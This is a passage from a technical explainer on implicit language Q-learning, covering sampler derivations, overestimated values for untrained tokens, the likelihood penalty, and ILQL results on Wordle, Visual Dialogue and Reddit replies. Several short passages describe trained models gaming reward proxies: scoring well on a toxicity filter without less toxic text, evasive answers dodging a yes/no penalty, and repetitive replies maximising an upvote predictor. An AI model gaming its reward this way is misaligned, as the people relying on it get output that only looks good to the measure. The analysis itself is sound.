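The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as π moves away from π_β. Suppose that we want the π that maximises

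J(π) = Σ π(a) · Q(a) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_β)

at a single history, with Q fixed. Let π* be the distribution proportional to π_β(a) · exp(βQ(a)), and let Z* be the sum that normalises it. By definition, βQ(a) = log π*(a) − log π_β(a) + log Z*. If we substitute this into J, the terms in log π_β cancel, leaving

J(π) = (1/β) · [ log Z* − KL(π ‖ π*) ]

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence in the second is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique best choice. Kumar and colleagues use the same result, with β = 1 and an arbitrary reference distribution, to derive variants of conservative Q-learning.

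The penalty has strength 1/β, so a larger β penalizes departures from the data less. At β = 0.5 in the example, the sampler's average Q is 8.76 and its divergence from the data is 1.47. The penalty is then 2 × 1.47 = 2.94, which leaves J = 5.81, the highest value any distribution over the three tokens can reach.

The derivation penalises divergence from the behaviour model only at the current token, and Q includes no penalty for divergence at later tokens. A method that penalised divergence over the whole reply would subtract those later penalties from Q and use (1/β) · log Z* as the value of a history. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues describe Extreme Q-learning, which learns such a value using the exponential loss.

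### Why V drops out

V(h) is the same for every token, so the factor exp(−βV(h)) appears in the numerator and every term of the sum, and cancels. Changing V(h) from 5.89 to 2.6 or 100 in the example changes the scores but leaves the probabilities at 0.03, 0.16 and 0.81. A program could skip the V head while generating and produce the same distribution over tokens.

The expectile level τ can therefore affect sampling only through the targets that trained Q. For a token that ends the episode, the target is the reward alone, so τ makes no difference. For earlier tokens, the target contains V(h′), and τ matters most when a token can lead to both good and bad continuations. In the film-review example, the continuations of "wasn't" are worth 0 at τ = 0.9 and 0.83 at τ = 0.99, while "was" is worth 0.5 at both settings. With β = 2, the values multiply the odds of "wasn't" against "was" by 0.37 at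 τ = 0.9 and by 1.95 at τ = 0.99.

This cancellation is exact for fixed Q values. In the original system, though, the Q and V heads share a transformer, so changing τ also changes the gradients that train it. This could shift Q slightly even where the targets stay the same.

### The sampler and the policy behind V

The sampler uses exponential weights, whereas the policy whose value is V uses only two weights. Original IQL has the same mismatch because it also trains its separate policy with exponential weights. *AlignIQL* (2024) points out that this trained policy is not guaranteed to be the one whose value IQL has learned.

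The table shows that the sampler and the policy behind V can differ even when their average Q is the same. At β = 0.25 the sampler's average Q is 5.89, equal to V at τ = 0.9. The sampler chooses the three tokens 18, 39 and 43 per cent of the time, while the policy behind V chooses them 28, 22 and 50 per cent of the time. The sampler also stays closer to the data, with a divergence of 0.44 compared with 0.51, as the derivation requires.

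The method does not tie β to τ, so the value learned with τ usually differs from the average reward from sampling with β, and this can distort earlier choices. Suppose that one earlier token leads to a certain reward of 7 and another leads to the history in the example, with no discount. Q is 7 for the first token and 5.89 for the second, although a sampler with β = 0.5 would average 8.76 after the second. The error reverses at β = 0.1, where the sampler would average only 3.73 after the second token, but the token's Q-value is still higher than that of a token leading to a certain reward of 5.

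### Tokens that training never touched

IQL never evaluates Q for actions outside the dataset, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls its critical property. In the robot experiments, Kostrikov and colleagues trained the policy by weighted imitation of recorded actions, so neither learning nor acting required the Q value of an unrecorded action. ILQL also avoids unrecorded actions when learning its value targets, but when it generates text, the sampler looks up Q for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, recorded or not.

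If the example had a fourth token that never follows this history in the data, the behaviour model might give it a probability of 0.0001 and the Q head might output 30 for it. V would stay at 5.89, but at β = 0.5 the fourth token's weight would be 0.0001 × exp(15), or about 327, while the other three tokens' weights total 18.3. The sampler would pick the untrained token about 95 per cent of the time.

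The untrained token's share of the sampling probability is only 6 per cent at β = 0.25, but it exceeds 99.99 per cent at β = 1. The behaviour model assigns this token a thousandth of the probability it assigns to the token worth 10, the best one recorded. The exponential weight makes up for that factor of a thousand when β times the difference in Q exceeds 6.9. Here the difference is 20, so the untrained token becomes the more likely of the two once β passes 0.35. At β = 4, a difference of about 1.7 would be enough.

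Less extreme errors can also cause trouble. Suppose that the behaviour model gives tens of thousands of implausible tokens a combined probability of 1 per cent. Their Q values have the same average as those of the plausible tokens, but with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The exponential increases the weight of overestimated tokens more than it reduces the weight of underestimated ones, so on average it multiplies the combined weight of the implausible tokens by exp(β²/2). Their share rises to 1.6 per cent at β = 1, 7 per cent at β = 2 and 48 per cent at β = 3. Even with a share of 1 per cent at each token, 18 per cent of twenty-token replies contain at least one implausible token. After that token, the history is unfamiliar, and the Q values for the next choice become less reliable too.

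In games where every reward is zero or negative, untrained Q values may be too high. A new network's outputs usually start near zero, which is the best possible score in these games. Training lowers the Q values of recorded tokens to, for example, −3 or −10, but a token that never occurs in the data may keep a value near zero, depending on how the network generalises.

Kumar and colleagues measured a similar error on a simulated hopping robot. During training, they compared the highest Q among randomly drawn actions with the Q of the recorded action. When they trained an earlier method that kept its backups close to the data on an expert's recordings, the best random action had the higher Q, and the gap grew as training went on. The problem persisted even with a million samples. Keeping backups close to the data thus did not prevent the network from overrating actions absent from the data.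 Under conservative Q-learning, the recorded actions generally had the higher values.

### Filtering the candidates

One remedy is to filter tokens by their probability under the behaviour model before applying Q. Top-p filtering keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p, and discards the rest. With p = 0.95, it keeps the three recorded tokens in the example and discards the fourth, whose Q of 30 then no longer affects sampling. A lower p can also remove good tokens. With p = 0.9, the filter keeps only the first two tokens and discards the best token, which lowers the sampler's average Q at β = 0.5 from 8.76 to 3.42.

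The order of adding the values and filtering the tokens strongly affects which tokens can be sampled. If the program adds the values first and then applies top-p with p = 0.9, the untrained token alone has at least 90% of the probability, so it is the only one left. trlX also adds the values first, adding β times the advantage to the behaviour model's log-probabilities and then keeping the 20 highest totals by default. This removes the long tail of mediocre tokens, but a token with a badly inflated Q is likely to be among the 20.

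A lower temperature has the same problem. Dividing log-probabilities by a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. If we apply a temperature of 0.5 to the behaviour model alone, the untrained token's share in the example falls from 95 per cent to 1 per cent. But the best token's share is only 50 per cent, compared with 81 per cent without the untrained token, because the best token also has a low probability under the behaviour model. Applying the same temperature to the combined score instead raises the untrained token's share to 99.8 per cent. trlX divides the combined score by the temperature, so lowering the temperature strengthens the influence of both Q and the behaviour model.

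trlX has two other features that can help. When it generates, it uses the lower of the two target Q heads for each token, so an untrained token needs an inflated value from both. If the heads' errors were independent and normally distributed, about 68 of 50,257 tokens would exceed three standard deviations on one head, and about 0.1 on both. The heads share a transformer, so the real protection is probably weaker. For decoder-only models such as GPT-2, the user can also supply a list of tokens that may not follow the last one. trlX sets their probability to zero before it adds the values, and no Q can bring them back. That is useful in a game with known rules, but in conversation almost any word can follow another.

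### The likelihood term

Filtering leaves the untrained Q values as they are. The likelihood term in Snell and colleagues' loss lowers them directly:

α · [ log Σ exp Q(h, a′) − Q(h, a) ]

Here *a* is the recorded token and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss used to train language models to predict the next token, with the Q values in place of the usual logits. trlX computes it by passing the Q head's outputs to the standard cross-entropy function.

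This term is also the penalty in the main version of conservative Q-learning for discrete actions. Kumar and colleagues derive it by finding the distribution over actions that maximizes the average Q plus a bonus for spreading probability widely, then subtracting the average Q of the recorded actions. The best distribution is proportional to exp(Q), and substituting it makes the maximized part equal to the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all actions. In conservative Q-learning, the penalty protects the training targets, which use the values of actions that the learned policy would choose. ILQL needs the term mainly for generation, because its targets use only recorded tokens.

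Let s(a′) be the probability of token a′ under a softmax of the Q values. Each time h occurs in training, the term pushes every token's Q down in proportion to α · s(a′) and pushes the recorded token's Q up by α. The fourth token in the example has a Q 20 points above the next highest, so its s is very close to 1 and it receives almost all of the downward push.

A simpler, linear penalty would lower the average Q of tokens drawn at random. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this penalty pushes down equally on the values of all sampled actions, while the logarithmic form pushes mainly on the high ones. With a uniform draw over GPT-2's vocabulary, the linear penalty would push the overrated token down about 50,000 times more weakly than the logarithmic one. Robot actions are continuous, so methods for robots have to estimate the logarithm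 from samples, which Kumar and colleagues found difficult when actions have many dimensions. For text, the Q head outputs a value for every token, so the logarithm can be computed exactly.

The weight α sets how quickly the correction happens. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, lowering the fourth token's Q from 30 to about 10 takes roughly 200 visits to this history at α = 1 and two million at α = 0.0001. Optimisers that enlarge small gradients would reduce the difference, and a network also learns from similar histories. Given unlimited training, any α above zero would keep lowering an unrecorded token's Q, because no Bellman target counteracts this.

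### Counting the behaviour model twice

Cross-entropy on its own trains a model to reproduce the frequencies in the data. If it were the only loss on the Q head, it would drive Q(h, a) towards log π_β(a | h) plus a constant. The sampler would then multiply π_β(a | h) by exp(β · log π_β(a | h)), and choose tokens in proportion to

π_β(a | h)^(1 + β)

If Q only reproduced the behaviour model's log-probabilities, adding β times Q to those log-probabilities would count the behaviour model 1 + β times. Sampling would then be the same as imitation at a temperature of 1/(1 + β), and the rewards would have no influence. At β = 1, the three tokens in the example would have probabilities of 60, 38 and 2 per cent, so the token with the best outcome would become rarer than in the data.

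The Bellman error opposes this, and for a single history we can calculate the compromise. Suppose that y(a) is a fixed target for token a and p(a) its frequency in the data. The loss is lowest when every recorded token satisfies

Q(a) = y(a) + (α/2) · (1 − s(a)/p(a))

A token's Q value ends up below its target if its softmax share exceeds its frequency, and above it, by at most α/2, if its share is smaller. The Q values that fall most are those of the rare good tokens that the expectile is meant to find. With α = 1, the Q values in the example become 0.50, 4.33 and 6.19 instead of 0, 4 and 10. At β = 0.5, the best token's probability falls from 81 to 35 per cent, below the middle token's 55 per cent. V at τ = 0.9 falls from 5.89 to 4.28, and the backups pass this reduction to earlier tokens. With α = 0.0001, the Q values of the recorded tokens hardly change, and the best token's falls by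 less than 0.001.

When a history occurs only once, the recorded token has p = 1. Under the formula, its Q stays at its target while every other token's Q keeps falling. The recorded token stands out equally whether the dialogue went well or badly. Where the network fits unique histories exactly, the likelihood term therefore only trains imitation, and the sampler repeats the recorded token.

In their study of customer dialogues, Sodhi and colleagues changed the term to compare the policy with the behaviour model's full distribution over next tokens, instead of with the recorded token alone. They recommend this where demonstrations are scarce. The behaviour model gives some probability to several plausible tokens even after a history that occurs only once in the data, so their version does not push down every alternative to the recorded token.

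Their formula also changes the effect of a strong penalty. It applies the divergence to the combined policy, which already includes the behaviour model. If we normalise that policy, the divergence is zero when Q is the same for every token. A large α would therefore push Q towards the same value for every token, returning the sampler to the behaviour model without counting it twice. This depends on the software following the formula. If it compared a softmax of Q alone with the behaviour model, a large α would again push Q towards log π_β, and the sampler would still count the behaviour model twice.

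Sodhi and colleagues found that ILQL improved on their shopping dialogues as α rose to about 0.05, then got worse as the penalty began to dominate the other losses. A given α distorts values more when the differences in reward are small, and their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so their best α can't be carried over to a game scored in whole points.

### Choosing by Q alone

As β grows without limit, the behaviour model stops affecting the choice and the sampler always takes the token with the highest Q, as in ordinary Q-learning. This removes the double counting, but the sampler may then pick untrained tokens unless the likelihood term has lowered their Q-values.

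Snell and colleagues tested this on Wordle games played by people. With α = 0.0001, choosing greedily by Q alone scored −6.00, the worst possible result, which means the model never found the word in its six guesses. With the behaviour model included, ILQL scored −2.13, well above the −2.83 that Hong and colleagues measured for plain imitation. The values evidently held useful information, since adding them to a language model produced good play, but they were unreliable for choosing from the whole vocabulary on their own.

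A few letters with inflated values could cause this failure even with Wordle's tiny vocabulary, because each wrong letter leads to a sequence that the recorded players never typed. Every wrong guess loses a point and no reward is above zero, so values left near zero would also rank above any accurate estimate. Either effect would explain a score of −6.00, but the score alone isn't enough to tell which occurred.

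In Visual Dialogue, Snell and colleagues used α = 1.0, and choosing by Q alone worked. The difference in α is a plausible explanation. Suppose two tokens lead to the same reward, with one making up 90 per cent of the data and the other 10 per cent. By the formula above, the common token's Q is 0.97 higher than the rare one's at α = 1, but only 0.0002 higher at α = 0.0001. The Q values of unrecorded tokens also fall much further at α = 1 in the same amount of training. At α = 1, Q therefore contains a partial copy of the behaviour model, which can steer greedy choices towards plausible text.

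*A Connection between One-Step Regularization and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers some theoretical support for the idea that a sufficiently strong penalty on Q can replace a separate behaviour model. It compares methods that penalise the values with single-step methods that restrict the policy directly, and predicts that the two will behave most alike when the penalty coefficient is 1. But the analysis depends on a critic trained with cross-entropy, whereas ILQL fits Q to its Bellman targets with a squared error, so the coefficient of 1 may not correspond to α = 1.

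The link between α and these two results is still an inference. It is consistent with Snell and colleagues' early finding that generating from the values alone required careful tuning of α. But Wordle and Visual Dialogue also differ in their vocabularies, their rewards and how predictable their recorded players are, and any of these could affect the values the network assigns to unseen tokens. A direct test would be to train on the Wordle games with several values of α, holding everything else fixed, and compare greedy play by Q with play that includes the behaviour model.

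## What did the method achieve in its first tests on text?

In 2022, Snell and colleagues tested ILQL on the word game Wordle, on Visual Dialogue and on replies to Reddit comments. All the systems started from GPT-2 small, which was small even by 2022 standards, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing ways of training on the same data.

On their project page, Snell and colleagues argue that a lack of tasks that are easy to set up and can be scored reliably in simulation had slowed work on reinforcement learning for language. They offer Wordle as a benchmark because a program can run the game and score it without judging any prose. After each guess, coloured squares show which letters are correct, misplaced or absent, and scores run from 0 for a correct first guess to −6 for failing to find the word.

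Ordinary Wordle fixes a secret word at the start, but Sea-Snell's version keeps a list of the words that fit all the clues so far. For each guess, it draws a random word from that list and colours the guess as if that word were the secret, so the clues alone determine what can happen next. If all words are equally likely at the start, the words that still fit remain equally likely after each clue, so any sequence of colours has the same probability as in the ordinary game.

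### Games that mislead a single-step method

For the first experiment, Snell and colleagues mixed games from three programmed players. A strong player supplied 9 per cent of the games, and two weaker players supplied 45.5 per cent each. One weaker player opens like the strong player and then wastes its guesses, while the other is mediocre throughout. The mixture has the same structure as the film reviews, where the best sentences and many of the worst began with "The movie wasn't".

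The strongest Wordle player in Sea-Snell's code chooses, from the words that fit the clues, the one whose colours should most narrow the list of possible answers. Sea-Snell labels this player optimal, although it looks only one guess ahead, and describes its results as an approximate upper bound on what any player could achieve.

Invented scores show how the mixture misleads a single-step method. Suppose the strong player averages −2, the player that copies its opening averages −6, and the mediocre player averages −4. After the shared opening, about one game in six belongs to the strong player, so the average score is

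(1/6) × (−2) + (5/6) × (−6) ≈ −5.33

The single-step method learns this average and ranks the mediocre player's opening, worth −4, above the shared opening. If we treat the rest of the game as one choice, the shared opening's expectile value is −3.43 at τ = 0.9, so ILQL ranks it higher. At τ = 0.8 the value is −4.22, and ILQL wrongly ranks it lower, as the single-step method does. The ranking switches at τ ≈ 0.83.

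ILQL outscored the single-step method on these games. Snell and colleagues' main text and figure caption contradict each other about which states get the higher Q-values. By the calculation above, a single-step method should give higher values to the mediocre player's states, while ILQL should give higher values to the states on the strong player's route.

The experiment shows that repeated backups can correct a mistake that a single step of improvement can't. It doesn't measure how often the mistake occurs in ordinary text, because the researchers chose what share of the games each player supplied. With the invented scores, the single-step method would choose correctly if the strong player supplied more games than the player that copies its opening.

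### Wordle games from Twitter

The second Wordle experiment used 214,930 games that people had posted on Twitter. These posts show the coloured squares but not the guesses, so the researchers had to find words that would produce the same colours. Sea-Snell's repository includes word lists for this, each combining the answers for the days of the tweets with 200, 400 or 800 random words from the official list.

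The training data therefore combine colours from real players' games with reconstructed guesses. Five grey squares could follow a clever opening that tests five common letters or a careless one that tests rare letters, and the reconstruction treats both the same way. The data preserve how quickly people closed in on the answer, but only part of how they chose their words. A shorter word list also makes the game easier, so scores on one can't be compared with people's scores in the real game.

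Plain fine-tuning scored −2.61, imitation of the best games −2.38, the single-step method −2.23 and ILQL −2.13. Using the rewards clearly helped, but the single-step method already achieved about four fifths of ILQL's gain over plain fine-tuning. ILQL's lead of 0.10 over the single-step method equals one fewer wrong guess in every ten games, and it is only slightly larger than the 0.08 difference between this ILQL score and the −2.21 that Hong and colleagues measured.

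Given the synthetic experiment, we would expect a small difference. People who open well usually go on to play sensibly, so the average outcome after a good opening is already good. The single-step method can therefore rank the openings correctly without the expectile.

### Questions about photographs

Snell and colleagues tested a trained questioner in Visual Dialogue by having it talk to a simulated answerer. ILQL learned only from recorded human conversations, so it could not adapt its questions to this answerer's habits during training.

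They trained questioners for the standard reward, which only counts the turns until the picture is identified, for the yes/no reward, and for a third reward that penalises yes/no questions even more heavily.

ILQL brought no gain on the standard reward, which the questioners in the data were already pursuing. On their project page, Snell and colleagues describe ILQL as generally the better performer in each setting, which overstates its result on this reward.

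On the yes/no reward, ILQL did come out ahead.

| Method | Average score, yes/no reward | Share of ILQL's gain over plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −10.85 | 0% |
| Imitation of the best dialogues | −7.48 | 64% |
| Decision Transformer | −6.70 | 79% |
| Single-step method | −5.91 | 94% |
| ILQL | −5.57 | 100% |

If plain fine-tuning and ILQL needed the same number of turns to identify the picture, the 5.28-point difference between them would mean that ILQL received 2.6 fewer "yes" or "no" answers per dialogue. The difference between ILQL and the single-step method is 0.34 points, or about one such answer in every six dialogues. As in Wordle, most of the gain comes from learning values, and repeated backups add a little more.

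The single-step method may do so well here because the penalty comes soon after its cause. Averaging over the recorded continuations of "Is" and "What" is enough to show that "What" is safer. A single-step method would have more trouble if a good question usually led the recorded speakers to ask a bad one on the next turn.

In the sample dialogues on the project page, the questioners ask fewer yes/no questions as the penalty increases. All three rewards use the same recorded conversations and change only their scores. An organisation could likewise change a dialogue model's goal without recording new conversations, if some of the old ones already contain the behaviour it wants. If every recorded question began with "Is", Q-learning would have no evidence about questions beginning with "What".

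The reward also depends on the answerer's words, which are only a proxy for how informative the answer is. A question answered "I think so" reveals no more than one answered "yes", but it avoids a penalty on "yes" and "no". The scores in the table measure how well each method optimised the stated reward, so a person reading the dialogues might rank the methods differently.

### Reddit replies and noisy labels

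In the Reddit task, the model reads a comment and writes a reply. One reward comes from a toxicity filter that Sea-Snell's code calls through OpenAI's GPT-3 interface. The other is based on upvotes, which Reddit users give to comments they approve of. Nobody has voted on a newly generated reply, so a trained model predicts how users would vote on it. The upvote scores below are therefore predictions, even for systems that learned from real votes.

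Both rewards are noisy. People disagree about what is toxic, and a comment's votes also depend on when it appeared and who happened to see it. Snell and colleagues argue that this noise is why learning from the reward works better here than imitating filtered data. Filtering keeps poor comments that got a good label by luck, whereas a value function estimates the average reward for comments of that kind, so a few lucky labels have little effect.

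For example, suppose that friendly and borderline replies are equally common in the data. Friendly replies get a good label 90 per cent of the time, and borderline replies get one 60 per cent of the time. A good label is worth 10 points and a bad label is worth 0.

| Method | Friendly replies | Good labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 50% | 75% |
| Imitation of replies with good labels | 60% | 78% |
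| Learned values, β = 1 | 95% | 89% |

After filtering, friendly replies outnumber borderline ones by only 90 to 60. A stricter filter wouldn't help, because no label is better than "good". The learned values are 9 for friendly replies and 6 for borderline ones, and at β = 1 this difference of 3 multiplies the odds of a friendly reply by exp(3), or about 20. If the labels had no noise, friendly replies would always be labeled good and borderline ones never would, so the filter would remove every borderline reply and learned values would have no advantage.

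The argument applies to any method that learns average rewards, including the single-step method, so it is not a reason to prefer the expectile. It also depends on the network generalising across similar replies instead of memorising each label.

Snell and colleagues also asked people to judge whether generated replies were toxic. The raters found 43 of 159 replies (27 per cent) toxic after plain fine-tuning, compared with 4 of 164 with ILQL at β = 4 and none of 164 at β = 32. The difference is clear even with these small samples. The 95 per cent intervals are roughly 21 to 34 per cent for plain fine-tuning and 1 to 6 per cent for ILQL at β = 4. At β = 32, the true rate could still be almost 2 per cent.

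Human raters also found that the replies had improved. Their ratings matter because ILQL had trained on the filter's labels, and a model can learn to score well on a filter without writing less toxic text. Most of the improvement had already occurred at β = 4, and the data don't show a reliable difference between that setting and β = 32.

### How much variety the reward costs

A reply can be harmless without being interesting or relevant, and neither Reddit reward measures whether the model keeps giving the same reply. Snell and colleagues therefore also measured the entropy of the generated text at different values of β. Entropy is the average of −log π over the replies the model writes, where π is the probability of the reply, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the model always writes the same reply.

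| β, trained on real upvotes | Reward (maximum 10) | Entropy in nats | Equivalent number of equally likely replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.29 | 39 | about 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| 32 | 9.83 | 0.18 | 1.2 |

The last column is the exponential of the entropy. The entropies must refer to whole replies, because the entropy of a single choice among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens is at most 10.8 nats. An entropy of 39 nats would fit a twenty-token reply with about seven equally likely options at each token. An entropy of 0.18 nats would fit a model that writes one reply 96 per cent of the time and a second one otherwise.

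At β = 32, the model's choice of token is almost deterministic. Suppose two tokens differ in Q by 0.1, a hundredth of the maximum reward. At β = 1, this difference multiplies the odds of the token with the higher Q by 1.1, but at β = 32 it multiplies them by 25. Errors of this size in Q would not be surprising, so some of the model's near-certain choices probably result from them.

The score of 9.83 shows that ILQL can find text that the upvote predictor rates very highly. It is much weaker evidence that the model would be popular on Reddit. The predictor scores each reply separately, so repeating a pleasant sentence a thousand times doesn't lower its score, although real users would soon tire of it. A model can also give repetitive replies to any one comment and still reply differently to different comments. That would be acceptable at a help desk, where one good answer to each question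 is enough, but less so in open conversation.

Avoiding toxicity does not by itself require this loss of variety. Raters judged 73 per cent of the replies from plain fine-tuning harmless. A filter that matched their judgements could discard the rest. This would take about 1.4 attempts per reply kept and preserve the relative frequencies of the harmless replies. The KL divergence from the fine-tuned model would be −log 0.73, or only 0.32 nats. Real filters make mistakes, and this approach needs one whenever the model generates text, while ILQL needs the filter only to label its training data. But the calculation suggests that a high β removes many harmless replies along with the toxic ones.

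High upvote scores may require a larger β, and so a larger departure from the data, since few ordinary replies may score near 10. For fixed Q values at a single history, the sampler's average Q rises with β at a rate equal to the variance of Q among the tokens it samples. But once the sampler almost always picks the same token, that variance is close to zero, and raising β further barely increases the average Q.

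The single-step method matched ILQL's toxicity score but scored lower on real upvotes, at 6.23. Label noise doesn't readily explain this gap, because noise should, if anything, do less harm to the single-step method's mean than to ILQL's upper expectile.

The single-step score is also almost identical to the 6.29 that ILQL achieved at β = 1. A single-step model could get this score if its Q values barely differed between good and bad replies, or if β was too small for the differences it had learned. One score per method isn't enough to distinguish these explanations from a real benefit of repeated backups. Measuring reward and entropy for both methods over the same range of β would show whether ILQL gets more reward at the same entropy or only concentrates more on a single reply.

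## Which design choices do the results depend on?

Most of the evidence about ILQL's design comes from Visual Dialogue with the yes/no penalty. Snell and colleagues used this reward for their ablations (experiments that change one part of a method at a time) because the methods score nearly the same under the standard reward. Each score is an average over 1,024 test dialogues.

### The expectile level

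The table gives the yes/no score for every combination of expectile level and β. The row marked ∞ means choosing by Q alone.

| β when generating | τ = 0.5 (single-step) | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −6.87 | −6.65 | −6.88 | −7.01 |
| 8 | −6.39 | −5.92 | −6.28 | −6.35 |
| 16 | −6.19 | −5.69 | −5.99 | −6.17 |
| ∞ | −5.91 | −5.57 | −5.64 | −5.89 |

Here τ = 0.7 is best in every row, although the convergence theorem favours a high τ. Raising τ to 0.9 approximates the in-dataset maximum more closely but does no better than the plain mean. At τ = 0.7 the policy behind V can favour one token over another by a factor of at most 2.3 relative to the data, compared with 9 at τ = 0.9, so the most useful values were those of a speaker only moderately better than the recorded ones. The pattern is much the same on Wordle, where the best scores on the human games were −2.23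 at τ = 0.5, −2.18 at 0.7, −2.13 at 0.8 and −2.26 at 0.9.

These differences are not large compared with the noise. The scores in the bottom row have margins of 0.13 to 0.15. If those are standard errors, ILQL's lead of 0.34 over the single-step method is a little under twice its own standard error. The rows also aren't independent evidence, because β only affects generation and all four scores in a column come from the same learned values.

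Results on the third Visual Dialogue reward, which also penalises evasive or wordy answers such as "I can't tell" and "yes it is", give firmer evidence for using an upper expectile at all. The best single-step score was −7.63, while ILQL reached −6.64 at τ = 0.7, −6.65 at 0.8 and −6.57 at 0.9. At every β, all three levels beat the single-step method by between 0.9 and 1.7 points, but the differences among the three are well within the noise. The gap is probably larger here because more of the recorded questions are penalised; plain fine-tuning's score falls from −10.85 to −15.16. This makes the average continuation after a good question worse, so a method that learns averages undervalues good questions by more.

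On Reddit, Snell and colleagues trained ILQL only at τ = 0.6, so those results can't show whether a higher level would help. They ran the single-step method over the same range of β. With real upvotes, the two methods are level at β = 1. Above that, ILQL's score rises with β, while the single-step method's falls to 4.66 at β = 2 and 0.09 at β = 8. At β = 8, the single-step method's entropy is zero to two decimals, and the upvote predictor rejects nearly all of its replies. Scores at such low entropy depend on very few sentences, and another training run might produce different ones. But ILQL was already ahead before the collapse, scoring 7.47 with 7.9 nats of entropy when the single-step method scored 4.66 with 15.8.

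The single-step method's perfect toxicity score also seems less impressive because its replies at β = 32 were probably empty. Their BERTScore against the human replies is exactly 0, while even poor matches in this experiment score about 0.8.

A more recent experiment favours a high τ. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to do household tasks and science experiments in text-based simulations. They learned Q and V as in IQL, with a whole utterance as the action, and final performance was better with τ = 0.9 than with lower values. Two features of their setting may explain the difference from Visual Dialogue. First, they model the simulations as deterministic, so there are no lucky replies for a high τ to overvalue. Second, the model chooses its next action from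 the current subtask, the latest observation and a short summary of progress, not the full history. Different recordings can then lead to the same or nearly the same input, so the expectile is taken over several actions.

### The headline score does not use the behaviour model

ILQL's best-known result, −5.57, comes from the bottom row of the table, which excludes the behaviour model. The best score with the behaviour model was −5.69, at β = 16. The difference of 0.12 is well within the noise.

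Snell and colleagues decoded greedily on this task, so the model always took the token with the highest combined score. If the behaviour model considers one token 100 times as likely as another, the rarer token is chosen only when its Q is higher by more than log(100)/β, which is 1.15 at β = 4 and 0.29 at β = 16. Scores on the yes/no reward improve with β at every τ. This is as expected, because a higher β makes the model imitate the recorded speakers less, and those speakers tend to ask yes/no questions, which this reward penalizes.

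The likelihood term still kept the questioner close to the data. That term was far weaker on the human Wordle games, where choosing actions by Q alone failed at every expectile level. It failed even at 0.5, so an overoptimistic expectile can't have caused the failure.

### Training a policy from the values

The original IQL trains a separate policy by advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which multiplies the log-likelihood of each recorded token by exp(β(Q − V)). As with trlX's weighted loss, a policy that fit this objective exactly would match the distribution ILQL computes during generation, so any difference between the two methods at the same β must come from imperfect learning. Snell and colleagues applied both methods to the same value function.

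| β | Advantage added while generating | AWR |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −6.65 | −5.96 |
| 8 | −5.92 | −11.75 |
| 16 | −5.69 | −12.11 |

AWR did better at β = 4, but at 8 and 16 it did worse than plain imitation. Snell and colleagues suspect that the weights make the gradients too noisy, and a rough calculation supports this. If advantages are normally distributed with a standard deviation s of 0.25, averaging with exponential weights is about as noisy as an unweighted average over a fraction exp(−β²s²) of the tokens. A batch of 64 dialogues with 70 questioner tokens each has 4,480 tokens, which is equivalent to about 1,650 equally weighted tokens at β = 4 and only about 80 at β = 8. At β = 16 a handful of tokens determine nearly the whole update, and the network has probably overestimated their advantages. Adding the advantage during generation avoids this problem because the behaviour model trains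 with equal weights.

The test may have understated how well AWR can perform. AWR's best result came at the lowest β tried, so a smaller value might have done better. Snell and colleagues also trained the policy after they had finished training the values. On robot tasks, Kang and colleagues found that this order lowered IQL's total return by 16.3 per cent compared with training policy and values together, although the value targets don't depend on the policy. A policy learning rate of 0.0001 instead of 0.0003 lowered the return by 14.4 per cent. Whatever its best score, AWR has a practical drawback, since each new β needs another training run, while ILQL can change β between replies.

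AWR can work for language models when the weights stay moderate. Zhen and colleagues divide the advantage by 0.95, which multiplies it by about 1.05, and report that larger and smaller multipliers did worse. The part of their system that chooses actions receives a reward of 1 for completing a subtask and 0 otherwise. If its values stay between 0 and 1, every weight lies between 0.35 and 2.9. *YIELD* (2026), which trains a dialogue model to draw information out of people, also uses AWR. It calculates the advantage as the observed return minus a learned V, with no Q function, so any luck in a conversation's outcome directly affects the weights.

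*Digi-Q* (2025) reports a less encouraging test. It trained a model to operate an Android phone from screenshots, then used one set of learned values to derive policies in several ways. On shopping tasks, the policy derived with AWR succeeded 19.4 per cent of the time, compared with 25.0 per cent for the policy that collected the data. The best method reached 58.0 per cent. It draws 16 candidate actions from a policy trained to imitate the data, then trains the final policy to copy the candidate with the highest Q if its advantage is positive. Success rose steadily as the number of candidates increased from 1 to 16.

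AWR's failure is more likely to come from considering only the recorded action than, as the researchers suggest, from staying too close to the data. They measured a KL divergence from the data of 2.84 for AWR's policy and 3.28 for the best method's, so AWR moved nearly as far without improving. When a situation occurs only once in the data, AWR can imitate the recorded action more or less strongly, but it never compares that action with an alternative. Sampling candidates makes the comparison possible, provided that Q is accurate for actions the data don't contain.

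Snell and colleagues also tried GOLD, a text-generation method from 2020 based on policy gradients. Like AWR, it trains on recorded tokens, but it multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the advantage itself, which lowers the probability of tokens with a negative advantage. It also multiplies by the model's current probability for the token, with a lower limit of u. Without the limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 gets a fiftieth of the weight of one with a probability of 0.5, and with u = 0.1 it gets a fifth. GOLD should therefore be slow to learn good questions that the model seldom generates, and this task requires learning them. Its best score was −7.58 at u = 0.1, and the other limits gave scores between −8.33 and −9.12.

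*Digi-Q* also tested a plain policy gradient, which raised the success rate to 37.5 per cent but varied most between runs. Its researchers suspect that negative weights caused the variation. A negative weight pushes a token's log-probability down, and it can fall without limit, whereas imitation stops once the model matches its targets.

### Tokens or whole utterances

ILQL can also treat a whole question as one action. Here the Q head outputs a single number at the end of the question, each backup spans a full turn, and there is no likelihood term. The model can't compute Q for every possible question, so it samples N questions from the behaviour model and asks the one with the highest Q. CHAI generates questions the same way but learns its values by conservative Q-learning. The table gives the best yes/no score for each combination.

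| How the values are learned | Action = token | Action = utterance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of recorded actions (single-step) | −5.91 | −7.35 |
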